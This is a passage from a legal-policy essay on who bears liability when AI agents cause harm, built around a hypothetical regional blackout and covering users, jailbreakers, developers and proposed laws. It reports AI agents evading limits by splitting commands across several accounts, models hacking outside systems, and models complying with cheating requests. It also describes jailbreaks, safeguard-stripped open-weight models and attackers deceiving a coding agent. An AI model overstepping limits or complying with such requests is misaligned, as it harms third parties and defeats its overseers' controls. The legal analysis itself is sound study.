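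A prosecution looks unlikely to succeed. Australia's hacking offense, as Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) describes it, covers unauthorized access to or modification of "restricted data", and it is debatable whether a waitlist is restricted if the software lets anyone delete names from it. The British equivalent requires an intention to gain unauthorized access, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, so carelessness may not be enough. In Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face that a defendant would have to be at least reckless, which he explains as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur. That is closer to what the Model Penal Code calls knowledge, and if courts required it, very few users in Andrew's position would be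 at risk.

Civil liability is a little easier to imagine. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer quoted by The Next Web, thinks a user who acted recklessly could be liable under existing law, depending on what the user had authorized and which risks were reasonably foreseeable. The day after the story appeared, Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD 2026), warned that ambiguous instructions can lead agents to take unsafe actions. It advised people to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review and approve the agents' actions. Users who ignore this advice will find it harder to argue that the risks were unforeseeable.

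### Vague goals and willful blindness

In effect, Roth argues that a user can ask for something improper without mentioning it. Managers have long done this with human staff by demanding a result and showing no interest in how the staff achieve it. Courts often treat willful blindness as knowledge, since otherwise people could escape conviction by not asking.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied whether AI makes this sort of evasion easier. Participants watched ten die rolls in private and reported the results. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on, up to 60 cents in total. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

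| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| They chose example reports to train the machine on | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first.

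Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's discomfort at seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who writes a rule has to spell out the lie, such as "if the die shows two, report six", while someone who turns a dial toward profit does not. But people using the dial were hardly ignorant of what they were asking for, since the only way to increase profit in this game was to report false numbers. When the researchers asked a separate group what the machine would do after training on each set of examples, the most common answers were correct. The vagueness seems to have spared participants from saying what they wanted, and perhaps from thinking about it. If so, it is a poor excuse, and a court would have good reason to hold such a user as responsible as one who had asked openly.

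The results differed when 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked people. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one participant who told the machine to do the right thing but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

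The machines were also much more likely than people to comply. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, reports that human agents carried out 42% of requests to cheat fully, even though they could earn a bonus for complying, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. In another experiment, where participants declared income subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, people carried out 26% of these requests and the machine carried out 61%.

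### From a die roll to mass death

Taking sixty cents of an experimenter's money is far less serious than causing 400 deaths. Cheating in the die game had no obvious victim and carried no penalty. In the tax game, where a charity lost out, people and machines both carried out fewer of the dishonest requests. Very few participants would have turned a dial toward a blackout, even if its labels were vague. The models tested are also old by now. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading companies usually refuse to do what Andrew's agent did.

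Another difference, which I think matters more than the size of the stakes, is that asking for more money in the die game meant asking for lies, whereas a household or business can lower its electricity bill in many honest ways. The request in variant B is therefore almost no evidence of whether the user would accept rule-breaking. The experiments are closer to Andrew's waitlist question, because he had no honest way to jump the queue. They would also be relevant to a user who asked for another 10% after his agent told him it had found every lawful saving.

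Suppose this user gets his 10%, but the region loses power and people die. His instruction was no worse than Andrew's, and the number of deaths cannot by itself make him guilty of homicide. Even if he was willing to cheat the power company, he is guilty of homicide only if he was aware of a risk to life, or was at least grossly careless in failing to notice it.

The size of the possible harm affects which risks are justifiable. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a stranger loses a place in a fitness class is trivial, but the same chance of killing 400 people amounts to an average of 0.4 deaths each time someone takes it, and no saving on a bill could justify that. So a user who knows that his agent can switch off cold stores across a region has to word his requests more carefully, and check the results more often, than one whose agent books gym classes. Whether he was reckless depends more on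 what he knew about the agent's reach than on how vaguely he wrote. If he believed that it controlled only his own freezer, he could send the same message without being reckless about anyone's life.

### How much of the blame belongs to users

In variant A, the user deserves the main blame, and hardly anyone disputes this. People disagree about variant B and the many cases like it.

The experiments on obedience give one reason to be strict with users. A manager who wants human staff to do something dishonest has to find people willing to do it, and in the die game more than half of the human participants were not. If machines refuse less often, more depends on the restraint of the person who gives the order. Another reason is that users would soon learn to give vague instructions if vagueness excused them.

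Precautions can also take little effort. Graham Barlow, a journalist at TechRadar, now ends every prompt by telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to do nothing irreversible without asking. Köbis and colleagues tried six kinds of warning against cheating, and the most effective was an explicit ban added to the end of the user's own instructions. Krook would hold users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. The idea that whoever delegates should be liable goes back at least to Roman law, which Mukherjee and Chang say made masters fully liable for business their slaves did on direct orders. For other dealings with a fund the slave managed, the master owed no more than the fund was worth.

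But the same experiments count against blaming users. Honesty fell from about 75% to about 15% when participants had a dial instead of a set of rules, and companies, not users, design the controls. Köbis and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance. They also doubt that bans in users' instructions can work on a large scale, because each task needs its own specific ban. The user in variant B would have had to think to forbid the agent from splitting its commands among several accounts, and he may not have known that it had access to more than one. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that the companies developing the most advanced models are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for those that host and deploy them. That seems right to me for variant B, unless the user ignored a warning.

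The user also can't pay for most of the harm. If he has $20,000, he can cover a millionth of the $20 billion in losses. Strict liability would ruin him without making him much more careful, because he can't lose more than he owns, however large the bill. The Roman limit would not solve this, since the money a user entrusts to an agent may be unrelated to the damage it can do.

Poverty does not make anyone less guilty, and prison is a threat even to people with no money. That threat can deter the user in variant A, and perhaps a user in variant B who reads the log and is tempted to let the agent continue. It can do little to deter a user who gave a reasonable instruction and saw nothing wrong, because he did not know there was any harm to prevent.

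## The person who removed the safeguards

Variant C involves a jailbreaker as well as a user, but jailbreakers do at least three different things.

Some people get past a model's safeguards by deceiving it for their own purposes. Such a person is also the user, so if he wants a blackout, he is in the same position as the user in variant A, except that his lies to the model are further evidence of his intent. Others publish or sell a method for getting past the safeguards or, like the person in variant C, release an altered copy of an open-weight model. They may never learn what other people did with their work. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can often block a published method, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

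### Causation through another person's free act

Lawyers in the English-speaking world usually divide causation into cause in fact and proximate cause, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains. Cause in fact usually means that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act. Proximate cause means, roughly, that the act was connected closely enough with the harm to make the defendant liable.

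The releaser could deny that he was a cause in fact by arguing that the original model might have blacked out the region too, since the agent in variant B got around its limits with its safeguards in place. An expert could test this by giving both versions the same task many times on a simulated grid. If the original broke its limits in 2% of runs and the altered copy in 60%, the blackout probably would not have happened with the safeguards in place. If the rates were equal, removing the safeguards did not make a blackout more likely, and courts do not generally hold people liable for acts that left the risk unchanged.

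A weaker defense would be that ten other altered copies were online, and the user would have taken one of those instead. Removing a safeguard resembles holding back a lifeguard who would have saved a drowning swimmer, and courts often treat holding the lifeguard back as causing the death. The person who did it is liable even if someone else stood ready to do the same.

Proximate cause is harder for the victims to show, because a later person's free choice can break the chain of causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this happens if the later person makes a significant difference to the outcome, has his own motive, acts voluntarily and without coercion, and is neither a young child nor insane. He must also be highly culpable, which usually means he intended the harm. Recklessness is sometimes enough, but negligence is not.

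In variant C, this makes the releaser's liability depend on what the user wanted. If the user wanted a blackout, he meets every condition, and he alone may be liable. If he only wanted a lower bill, he was probably negligent at most, so the chain of causation runs back to the releaser. The agent's own choices do not break that chain, because the agent is not a legal person. Oddly, the releaser would then be more likely to be liable when the user meant no harm than when he did, although safeguards are supposed to stop users who intend harm.

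An exception in American law mostly removes this oddity. *Johnston v. Harris* quotes it from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of case law that judges often follow. A later crime normally relieves an earlier careless person of liability, but not if he realized, or should have realized, that someone was likely to take the opportunity he had created. It also doesn't relieve him if the likelihood of such a crime is what made his conduct careless. California courts apply this second rule too, according to a decision reproduced by Alexi, a legal research service. For example, a landlord who leaves the front door's lock broken cannot blame everything on the burglar, because the lock is there to keep burglars out. Similarly, a safeguard against dangerous requests is there because someone might make them.

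It is unclear how likely a crime has to be for the releaser to be responsible, and for software the answer depends on whether one counts each user or the whole release. Suppose each person who downloads the altered copy has a one-in-100,000 chance of using it to cause a disaster. If 50,000 people download it, the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is about 39%. The releaser made one decision that covered all the users, so it seems fair to judge him by the 39% figure.

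Many people would still resist holding the person who removed the safeguards responsible. Robertson, in *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, writes that people ordinarily want to hold the mugger responsible, not someone more remote who was merely negligent. He adds that defendants in such cases often argue that they had no duty to protect a stranger. That argument is little help to someone who removed safeguards, because he took away an existing protection rather than just failing to help.

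### What aiding a crime requires

Victims could also claim that the releaser aided the user's crime. The leading American case on civil claims of this kind is the Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017 an attacker acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under an anti-terrorism statute, arguing that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and did too little about it. The justices unanimously rejected the claim. They started from an earlier decision that set three requirements:

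1. The person whom the defendant helped committed a wrongful act that caused an injury.
2. At the time, the defendant was generally aware of playing a part in something illegal or wrongful.
3. The defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrongful act.

The family had adequately alleged that ISIS committed a wrong and that the companies knew they were playing some part in its activities, but not that the companies had knowingly and substantially helped with the attack itself. The companies had treated ISIS much like any other user, and the family did not allege that anyone had used their platforms to plan the attack. The justices added that courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so a defendant who gave less help is liable only if he was more aware of what he was helping.

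For this reason, someone who posts a jailbreak publicly usually escapes liability for aiding. He may be sure that some readers have bad intentions, but he does not know of the particular crime and has done nothing aimed at making it succeed. An aider need not know every detail of a plan, and he can also be liable for further wrongs that were a foreseeable risk of the one he meant to assist. But a blackout is hardly a foreseeable risk of selling a jailbreak for making fake nude pictures. In variant C, the aiding claim fails if the user only wanted a lower bill and took reasonable care, because the user then committed no wrong that anyone could have aided.

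In 2025 the Supreme Court applied the same principles when it rejected Mexico's lawsuit accusing gun manufacturers of aiding illegal sales to drug cartels. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of the opinion, which contrasts Twitter with a mail-order pharmacy in a 1943 case. An average doctor needed at most 400 small morphine tablets a year, but the pharmacy sold one doctor 5,000 to 6,000 larger ones every month. Officials had warned the pharmacy that doctors were using it as an illegal source of drugs, but it still gave him discounts on his biggest orders and pressed him to buy more. Someone who sells jailbroken access, learns that the buyer is attacking a power grid and helps him when he gets stuck would be much closer to the pharmacy than to Twitter.

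The releaser in variant C falls between them. Like Twitter, he offered the same thing to everyone and had no special relationship with the user. But Twitter's alleged fault was a failure to act, whereas he made the model more dangerous. Frost Brown Todd's *Supreme Court Defines Limits of Social Media Company Liability* notes that the Court left room for claims against people who provide a routine service in an unusual way or sell very dangerous products.

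A March 2026 Supreme Court copyright decision suggests another way to draw the line. The Court held that an internet provider was not liable for its customers' illegal file-sharing. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains that a provider is now liable only if it induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. For over 50 years, lower courts had also found it enough to know about the infringement and materially contribute to it, but the Court seems to have abandoned that test, according to Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026). If judges extended the new rule to jailbreaks, much would depend on how the releaser described his copy of the model. Advertising it as good for attacking power grids would invite the crime, but calling it "uncensored"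 would be more ambiguous, since novelists and security testers might want such a model too.

Releasing the copy widely strengthens a claim of negligence, because the more people download it, the more foreseeable it is that one of them will do serious harm. It also weakens a claim of aiding, because the releaser knows less about each of them. Negligence therefore looks like the better claim for the blackout's victims, though ordinary negligence leads only to damages, and the releaser may have no more money than the user.

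### Identifying jailbreakers and reaching them

All this assumes someone can find the jailbreaker. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members used stolen customer credentials to get into AI services, altered what the services could do, and resold access with instructions for making prohibited content such as sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft divides the network into creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users.

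By February 2025 Microsoft had identified several members. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) names four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and lists seven more whose names Microsoft did not know. The lawsuit itself had produced leads, because suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another after the court let the company seize a website the network depended on.

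Naming these people was easier than bringing them under a court's power. Microsoft had to argue that a Virginia court had jurisdiction over foreign defendants, partly on the ground that organizations in Virginia manage .org and .net web addresses. A judge there can seize a web address from someone in Iran but cannot easily make him pay damages. Criminal cases might do more, and Microsoft said it was preparing referrals to American and foreign authorities. It also claimed that its legal action had a powerful deterrent effect on the network's members. Their quarrels are good evidence that the action disrupted the network, but little evidence of whether it deterred others from selling similar tools.

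Much of this lawsuit would be useless against the releaser in variant C. Microsoft mainly alleges that the defendants broke into its computers with stolen credentials. The releaser altered a model that its developer had offered for download, so he did not need to break into anything. Seizing his website would stop new downloads from it but would not remove the copy already on the user's machine.

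Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how attackers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. The attackers misled the model about who they were and what the work was for, and it then carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign. But according to Anthropic's full report, people chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, and decided which data to take. They are still the perpetrators, even though the agent did most of the work.

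Anthropic could investigate because the attackers' requests passed through its service. Over ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It concluded with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, but it named no individuals, reported no arrests and did not publish its evidence. Governments rarely hand over their own hackers, so losing some accounts may be the attackers' only penalty. If they had run an altered open-weight model on their own machines, no company would have had accounts to ban or a record of their requests.

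### The objection from security research

Many people who try to get past safeguards do it to find weaknesses before criminals do. If society blamed everyone who jailbreaks a model, these researchers would probably stop first, because they work under their own names while people like the members of Storm-2139 use aliases. Developers and the public would then learn about fewer weaknesses. Krook, for instance, relies on published research to show that even the best models can be jailbroken.

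*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) argues that researchers who test AI systems face legal risk. Security researchers have already faced legal action under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute, and they sought an exemption from a copyright law against bypassing digital locks because it hampered their work. Microsoft used both laws against Storm-2139, so honest researchers have some reason to worry about them.

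But the conduct in that case was very different from research, because studying a model's weaknesses does not require stealing a customer's credentials or selling access to strangers. The rules on aiding also protect a researcher who publishes a finding without knowing of any particular crime. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that AI companies promise not to sue people for good-faith research. That promise would not bind prosecutors, although the US Justice Department adopted a policy in 2022 against charging good-faith security researchers.

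Any such protection has to depend on what people do, because anyone can claim good intentions. The attackers in the espionage campaign told Claude they were doing defensive testing. It is harder to fake a record of telling the developer first, leaving other people's systems alone, and withholding working details until the developer has had time to respond.

This last precaution does not work for open-weight models, since the developer cannot fix copies that people already have. But a researcher can report that a model's safeguards are easy to remove without releasing a copy that lacks them. Blaming the releaser in variant C would therefore hinder security research fairly little. The case against someone who publishes only a method is weaker, because other researchers may need the details to check the result or build a defense.

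### Whether a foreseeable jailbreak moves blame to the developer

After these two cases, no developer can plausibly say that jailbreaks are unforeseeable. Krook notes that a developer could still point to its safeguards as proof that it did not intend the crime. That is a good defense against a charge that requires intent, but not against a claim of negligence. If a jailbreak had been public for months and the developer of a hosted model had done nothing about it, a criminal's use of it would be the hazard that made the developer's inaction careless, and so would not break the chain of causation.

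Criminal law may be more lenient toward developers. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), which examines German law on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, concludes that if a third party modifies a model, liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last. The original developer is further removed from the user who commits the crime. In variant C, liability would therefore fall mainly on the releaser.

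In a civil case, the victims could sue both the developer and the person who removed the safeguards. When several careless people each contribute to a harm, courts in the English-speaking world commonly hold each of them liable for all of it. Under that rule, a finding against the developer would not reduce the other person's liability to the victims, though a court might later divide the damages between the two.

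Even if a jailbreak was foreseeable, the developer is liable only if it failed to take a precaution that its duty of care required. Similarly, locksmiths know that burglars can pick locks, but people blame them for a burglary only if the lock was worse than it should have been. For an open-weight model, the developer has to take that precaution before release. The case against the developer is strongest if its own tests showed that anyone could remove the safeguards in an afternoon and that the model could then attack a power grid. The case is much weaker if removing them took months of expert work that nobody had thought possible.

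## The developer of the model

The developer in variant B had never heard of the user and may not have known that anyone was using its model to manage a region's electricity demand. But it trained the model that split its commands among several accounts to get around a limit.

### What developers can and cannot control

If a model learned in training to evade limits, a deployer can add instructions and outside checks, but it can seldom remove the tendency. The developer is also likely to hear about failures first, through its own tests and complaints from all its customers. A deployer might dismiss an odd event that it sees once in a year, while the developer could see the same event at fifty deployers. By September 2026, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their most advanced models hacked outside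 systems, including government websites.

A change to the model also reaches every agent that runs on the new version. If 200 deployers use the model to manage electricity and each spends $1 million on its own protection against evasion, they will spend $200 million in total. The developer might be able to train away the tendency to evade for $30 million. Economists who study law call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the least-cost avoider, and they generally want the law to hold that party liable.

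But the developer did not decide to connect the model to a power grid. The same model may write advertisements and check tax returns, and no company can test it for every job a customer might give it. The best protection in variant B was a cap on total load in equipment separate from the model, and someone who knew about grids was far more likely to think of it. The developer may therefore be the least-cost avoider of evasion in general, and the deployer the least-cost avoider of this blackout.

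In variant C the developer had even less control, because its only decision about the user's copy was to release the original model. This partly excuses the developer for what happened later, but it is also a reason to demand more care before the release. The developer could not withdraw the user's copy, so it should have taken fewer risks than a company that can withdraw a bad product.

### Negligence

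To win a negligence claim against the developer, the victims have to prove four things:

1. The developer owed them a duty to take reasonable care.
2. It failed to take that care.
3. The failure caused the blackout, both in fact and closely enough for the law.
4. They suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates.

The developer's duty of care looks easy to prove, because for about a century American manufacturers have owed one even to people who never bought anything from them, but courts may limit it when the harm is widespread. During New York's 1977 blackout, a tenant named Julius Strauss fell on the dark basement stairs of his building. Another case had already established that the power company, Consolidated Edison, was grossly negligent. But in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court held that the company owed Strauss no duty, because his landlord held the contract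 for lighting the stairs. The judges wanted to keep liability for a citywide blackout within manageable limits, and an AI developer facing claims from a whole region would ask for the same treatment. Many courts also refuse to compensate people who lost only money and suffered no injury or property damage, so some of the $20 billion might not be recoverable even if the developer was plainly careless.

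Courts and scholars often explain reasonable care with a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm it would prevent. The victims in variant B would look for a precaution that the formula required and the developer skipped, such as testing whether the model obeys limits when breaking them saves money. They would then have to show that this testing would have prevented the blackout.

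It is unclear how much testing a court would demand. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents define how careful AI companies have to be or who pays for the damage when an agent goes rogue. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland it is unsettled whether companies have any legal responsibility to secure their models against contributing to harm.

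In variant C, the careless act would have to be the release itself. A court would weigh the model's benefits to everyone who downloaded it against the chance that someone would strip its safeguards and do serious harm. A jury may be reluctant to make that judgment, which is much broader than deciding whether a company skipped a test. The Institute for Law & AI predicted in a statement to American senators that existing law will do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI.

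### Defective products

Product liability lets victims sue over a defect in the product, so they don't always have to prove fault in the company's conduct. In the United States, they must first persuade a court that software is a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a lawsuit over a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide. The court let the product claim proceed, ruling that the app could be a product because the claim concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. An agent that switches cold stores on and off seems easier to classify as a product than a chatbot, because hardly anyone would call its commands speech.

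American law recognizes three kinds of defect.

**Manufacturing defects.** A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from its maker's design, as a cracked bottle does. The maker is liable for injuries the defect causes, no matter how careful the maker was. This category seldom applies to AI, because every copy of a model is the same. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect. If courts agreed, and poor data had made the agent in variant B prone to evade limits, the victims would not have to show that the developer was careless.

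**Design defects** affect every copy of a model. Victims usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For variant B, they might point to a competitor's model that evades limits less often, or to the developer's own next version. Without such an example, they will struggle to prove this, because very few people outside the leading companies can train a model to show that a safer one was possible.

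**Inadequate warnings.** If the developer knew that its model evaded limits and didn't tell deployers, the victims have a good claim, provided a warning would have changed what the deployer did. A deployer who read the warning might have installed the separate cap.

A defect usually has to exist when the product leaves the maker's hands. The model in variant C still had its safeguards then, so the victims would have to argue that the safeguards were defective because they were so easy to remove, like a childproof cap that a child can open. They would also need to show that a safer design was possible. One may be possible for some dangers. For example, a developer could try to keep instructions for making a bioweapon out of the training data. But causing this kind of blackout takes only the ability to switch loads on and off, which the agent needs to do its job.

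### What reasonable care leaves unpaid

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. If the blackout has a 1% chance of happening each year without special precautions, its $20 billion in losses amount to an expected loss of $200 million a year. The developer can pay for safety training and add a program of further testing.

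| Precautions | Cost per year | Chance of a blackout per year | Expected loss per year | Cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $200 million | $200 million |
| Safety training | $30 million | 0.2% | $40 million | $70 million |
| Safety training and further testing | $80 million | 0.1% | $20 million | $100 million |

Hand's formula requires the safety training, which costs $30 million and prevents $160 million in expected losses, but not the further testing, which costs $50 million and prevents only $20 million. A developer that pays only for the training has taken reasonable care, but a one-in-500 chance of a blackout remains each year. If the blackout happens, the developer owes nothing, and the victims bear the whole $20 billion loss unless someone else is liable.

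Strict liability would make the developer pay for every blackout, but it would not make the developer buy the further testing, because the developer's total cost would still be lowest, at $70 million, with safety training alone. The level of precaution is therefore the same under both rules, though two other decisions can change.

One decision is whether to offer the agent at all. If the developer earns $25 million a year from the agent after paying for the training, it will sell the agent under a negligence rule, even though the expected loss to other people is $40 million a year. It would not sell the agent if it had to pay for that loss. The other decision is whether to look for better precautions. Perhaps $5 million of research would reveal a way to halve the remaining risk. A court can hardly blame the developer for not using a technique that nobody has discovered, but a developer that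 had to pay for every blackout would save $20 million a year by finding one.

These advantages shrink if the developer can't pay. A developer with assets of $5 billion expects to lose only 0.2% of that, or $10 million a year, so it would still sell the agent for a profit of $25 million. For this reason, supporters of strict liability often combine it with compulsory insurance or punitive damages.

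### Frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity

Strict liability under product law still requires a defect. A stricter rule applies to abnormally dangerous activities. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for damage to a neighbor's house even if the dynamite had no defect and the crew did everything right.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argued that courts should treat the training and deployment of the most advanced AI systems in this way. His reasons resemble those in the example above. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe, so a considerable risk remains even with reasonable care. Judges in negligence cases also mostly ask whether the defendant skipped a particular precaution, and rarely whether it should have built or released the system at all. Under Weil's rule,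 the victims in variant B would have to prove that the model caused the blackout, but not that anyone was careless or that the model was defective.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of tort law that judges often follow, sets two conditions for calling an activity abnormally dangerous. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

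Severe harm can make a risk highly significant even if its probability is low, so a one-in-500 chance each year of killing 400 people might well qualify. But a real developer would not have the figures in the table. The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that advanced agents sometimes evade limits in ways their makers did not expect, but much weaker evidence of how often this would kill people. A court would have to rely on experts who disagree about that.

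The harder condition to meet may be that the activity is not in common usage. Weil's supporters can say that only a handful of companies train frontier models, but the Restatement's commentary treats electricity as in common usage because its wires reach most homes, even though a single company may supply a whole town. AI is spreading in a similar way, and Eastland mentions banks, retailers and airlines that already use agents. The argument gets harder to win in court each year, though a legislature could impose the same liability whether or not AI is in common usage.

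An Alaska case suggests how the rule might work in variant C. In 1973, thieves broke into a storehouse of explosives near Anchorage and blew it up to hide the theft, damaging buildings as far as two miles away. The companies that stored the explosives argued that the thieves' crime relieved them of liability. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), Alaska's supreme court disagreed, because such a crime was not extraordinary enough to excuse them. If a court treated releasing an open-weight frontier model like storing explosives, it could reason the same way about someone who strips the model's safeguards. The developer would then be liable in variant C even if the user wanted the blackout.

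#### Lost benefits

Unlike dynamite, which mostly benefits the people who pay for the blasting, an AI agent may benefit many people who pay nothing. Suppose the agent also prevents smaller outages that would cause $100 million in losses each year to households that are not the developer's customers. Society gains from the agent, since this benefit exceeds the expected loss of $40 million, but the developer's profit is still $25 million. If the developer has to pay for the blackouts its agent causes, and nobody pays it for those the agent prevents, it will withdraw a product that does more good than harm.

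Herbosch counts benefits of this kind, along with complexity and opacity, among the few ways AI differs from ordinary products. He does not think these differences call for a new legal framework, and he expects targeted changes to existing law to be enough. Governments could address the problem by paying for public benefits directly, as they do with vaccines. That would preserve the developer's incentive to prevent blackouts, but someone would have to measure the outages that were avoided.

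#### Small and open developers

A university laboratory or small company earns little from releasing an open-weight model, and one liability claim could bankrupt it. If the law required such developers to have insurance before releasing models, many would probably stop doing so. The largest companies would then face less competition, and researchers would lose models they can inspect.

A blackout does the same harm to its victims whether a small laboratory or a large company trained the model. But a rule that applied only to models above a capability threshold would exempt most small developers, since few can afford to train a frontier model. The rule would still cover a large company that gives away a frontier model, and there seems to be little reason to exempt one.

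### The EU directive and the American bills

One new law in Europe and three proposals in the United States differ on whether victims have to prove fault. The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, once member states have written it into their own law. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts have to take account of foreseeable uses and of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the causal link once the victim shows that it is likely. This presumption would help victims in variant B, where even the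 engineers might not be able to explain why the agent split its commands.

A developer can escape liability if scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although the directive lets member states remove this defense in some circumstances. The defense would be weak in variant B, because it was publicly known by 2026 that agents tend to get around limits.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. Only natural persons can claim, and they cannot claim for property they use solely for work. The families of the 400 dead could sue, and so could a household whose heating system broke. The company that owned a cold store could not sue under the directive for its spoiled stock, and business losses like this would probably make up much of the $20 billion. Free and open-source software is exempt if its supplier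 is not engaged in a commercial activity. In variant C, this exemption would protect a hobbyist who trained the original model, but probably not a company that released it as part of its business.

The closest American counterpart is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025, as the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025). The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. In their own summary, Durbin and Hawley, in *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, explain that the bill prescribes no particular safety steps and relies on liability to give companies a reason to design safe systems. Victims could bring four kinds of claim against a developer:

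- It did not take reasonable care in designing the system.
- It did not take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express promise.
- The system was in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

A claim of careless design normally requires proof of a reasonable alternative design. A claim of defective condition does not, and it can succeed even if the developer took "all possible care", so it is the obvious choice for the victims in variant B. But the bill does not define a defective condition for this claim, so courts would have to decide whether a model that evades one limit in fifty is defective.

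Under the bill, a developer in variant C might still be strictly liable for harm caused by an altered model. The bill exempts developers from strict liability for harm that a "substantial modification" alone caused, but a change counts as one only if the developer neither authorized it nor reasonably anticipated it. Every developer of open-weight models now anticipates that someone will strip the safeguards, so the exception might not apply to the most common kind of tampering. A model bill from the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) has a similar exception, for a third party who "substantially and unforeseeably" alters a model. Under both bills, the exception gives developers less protection as methods of removing safeguards become better known.

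The AI LEAD Act covers financial losses as well as death, injury and damage to property. It lets individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general sue, but not companies, although the heading of the section on developers refers to harm to a "business or consumer". The cold store's owner might again have no claim, unless it could sue under state law, which the bill mostly leaves in place.

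In late September 2026, Senators Hawley and Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which is about hacking. Roll Call described it as a plan to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) says developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. These descriptions imply different standards, because a company can fail to be reasonable without being reckless. Both standards require fault, so neither would help the victims if the developer had taken reasonable care. The bill would cover the blackout only if the agent hacked something. Using accounts without permission might count as hacking, but turning on too many freezers at once would not.

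Hawley also wants the bill to make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy agents to commit crimes. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing on September 30, warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote for human offenders. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

Representative Lori Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft on October 7, 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. In the numerical example, the draft is the only one of the three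 American proposals that plainly moves the remaining $20 billion loss to the developer without making the victims prove a defect.

| Rule | Must victims prove fault? | Harm covered | Status |
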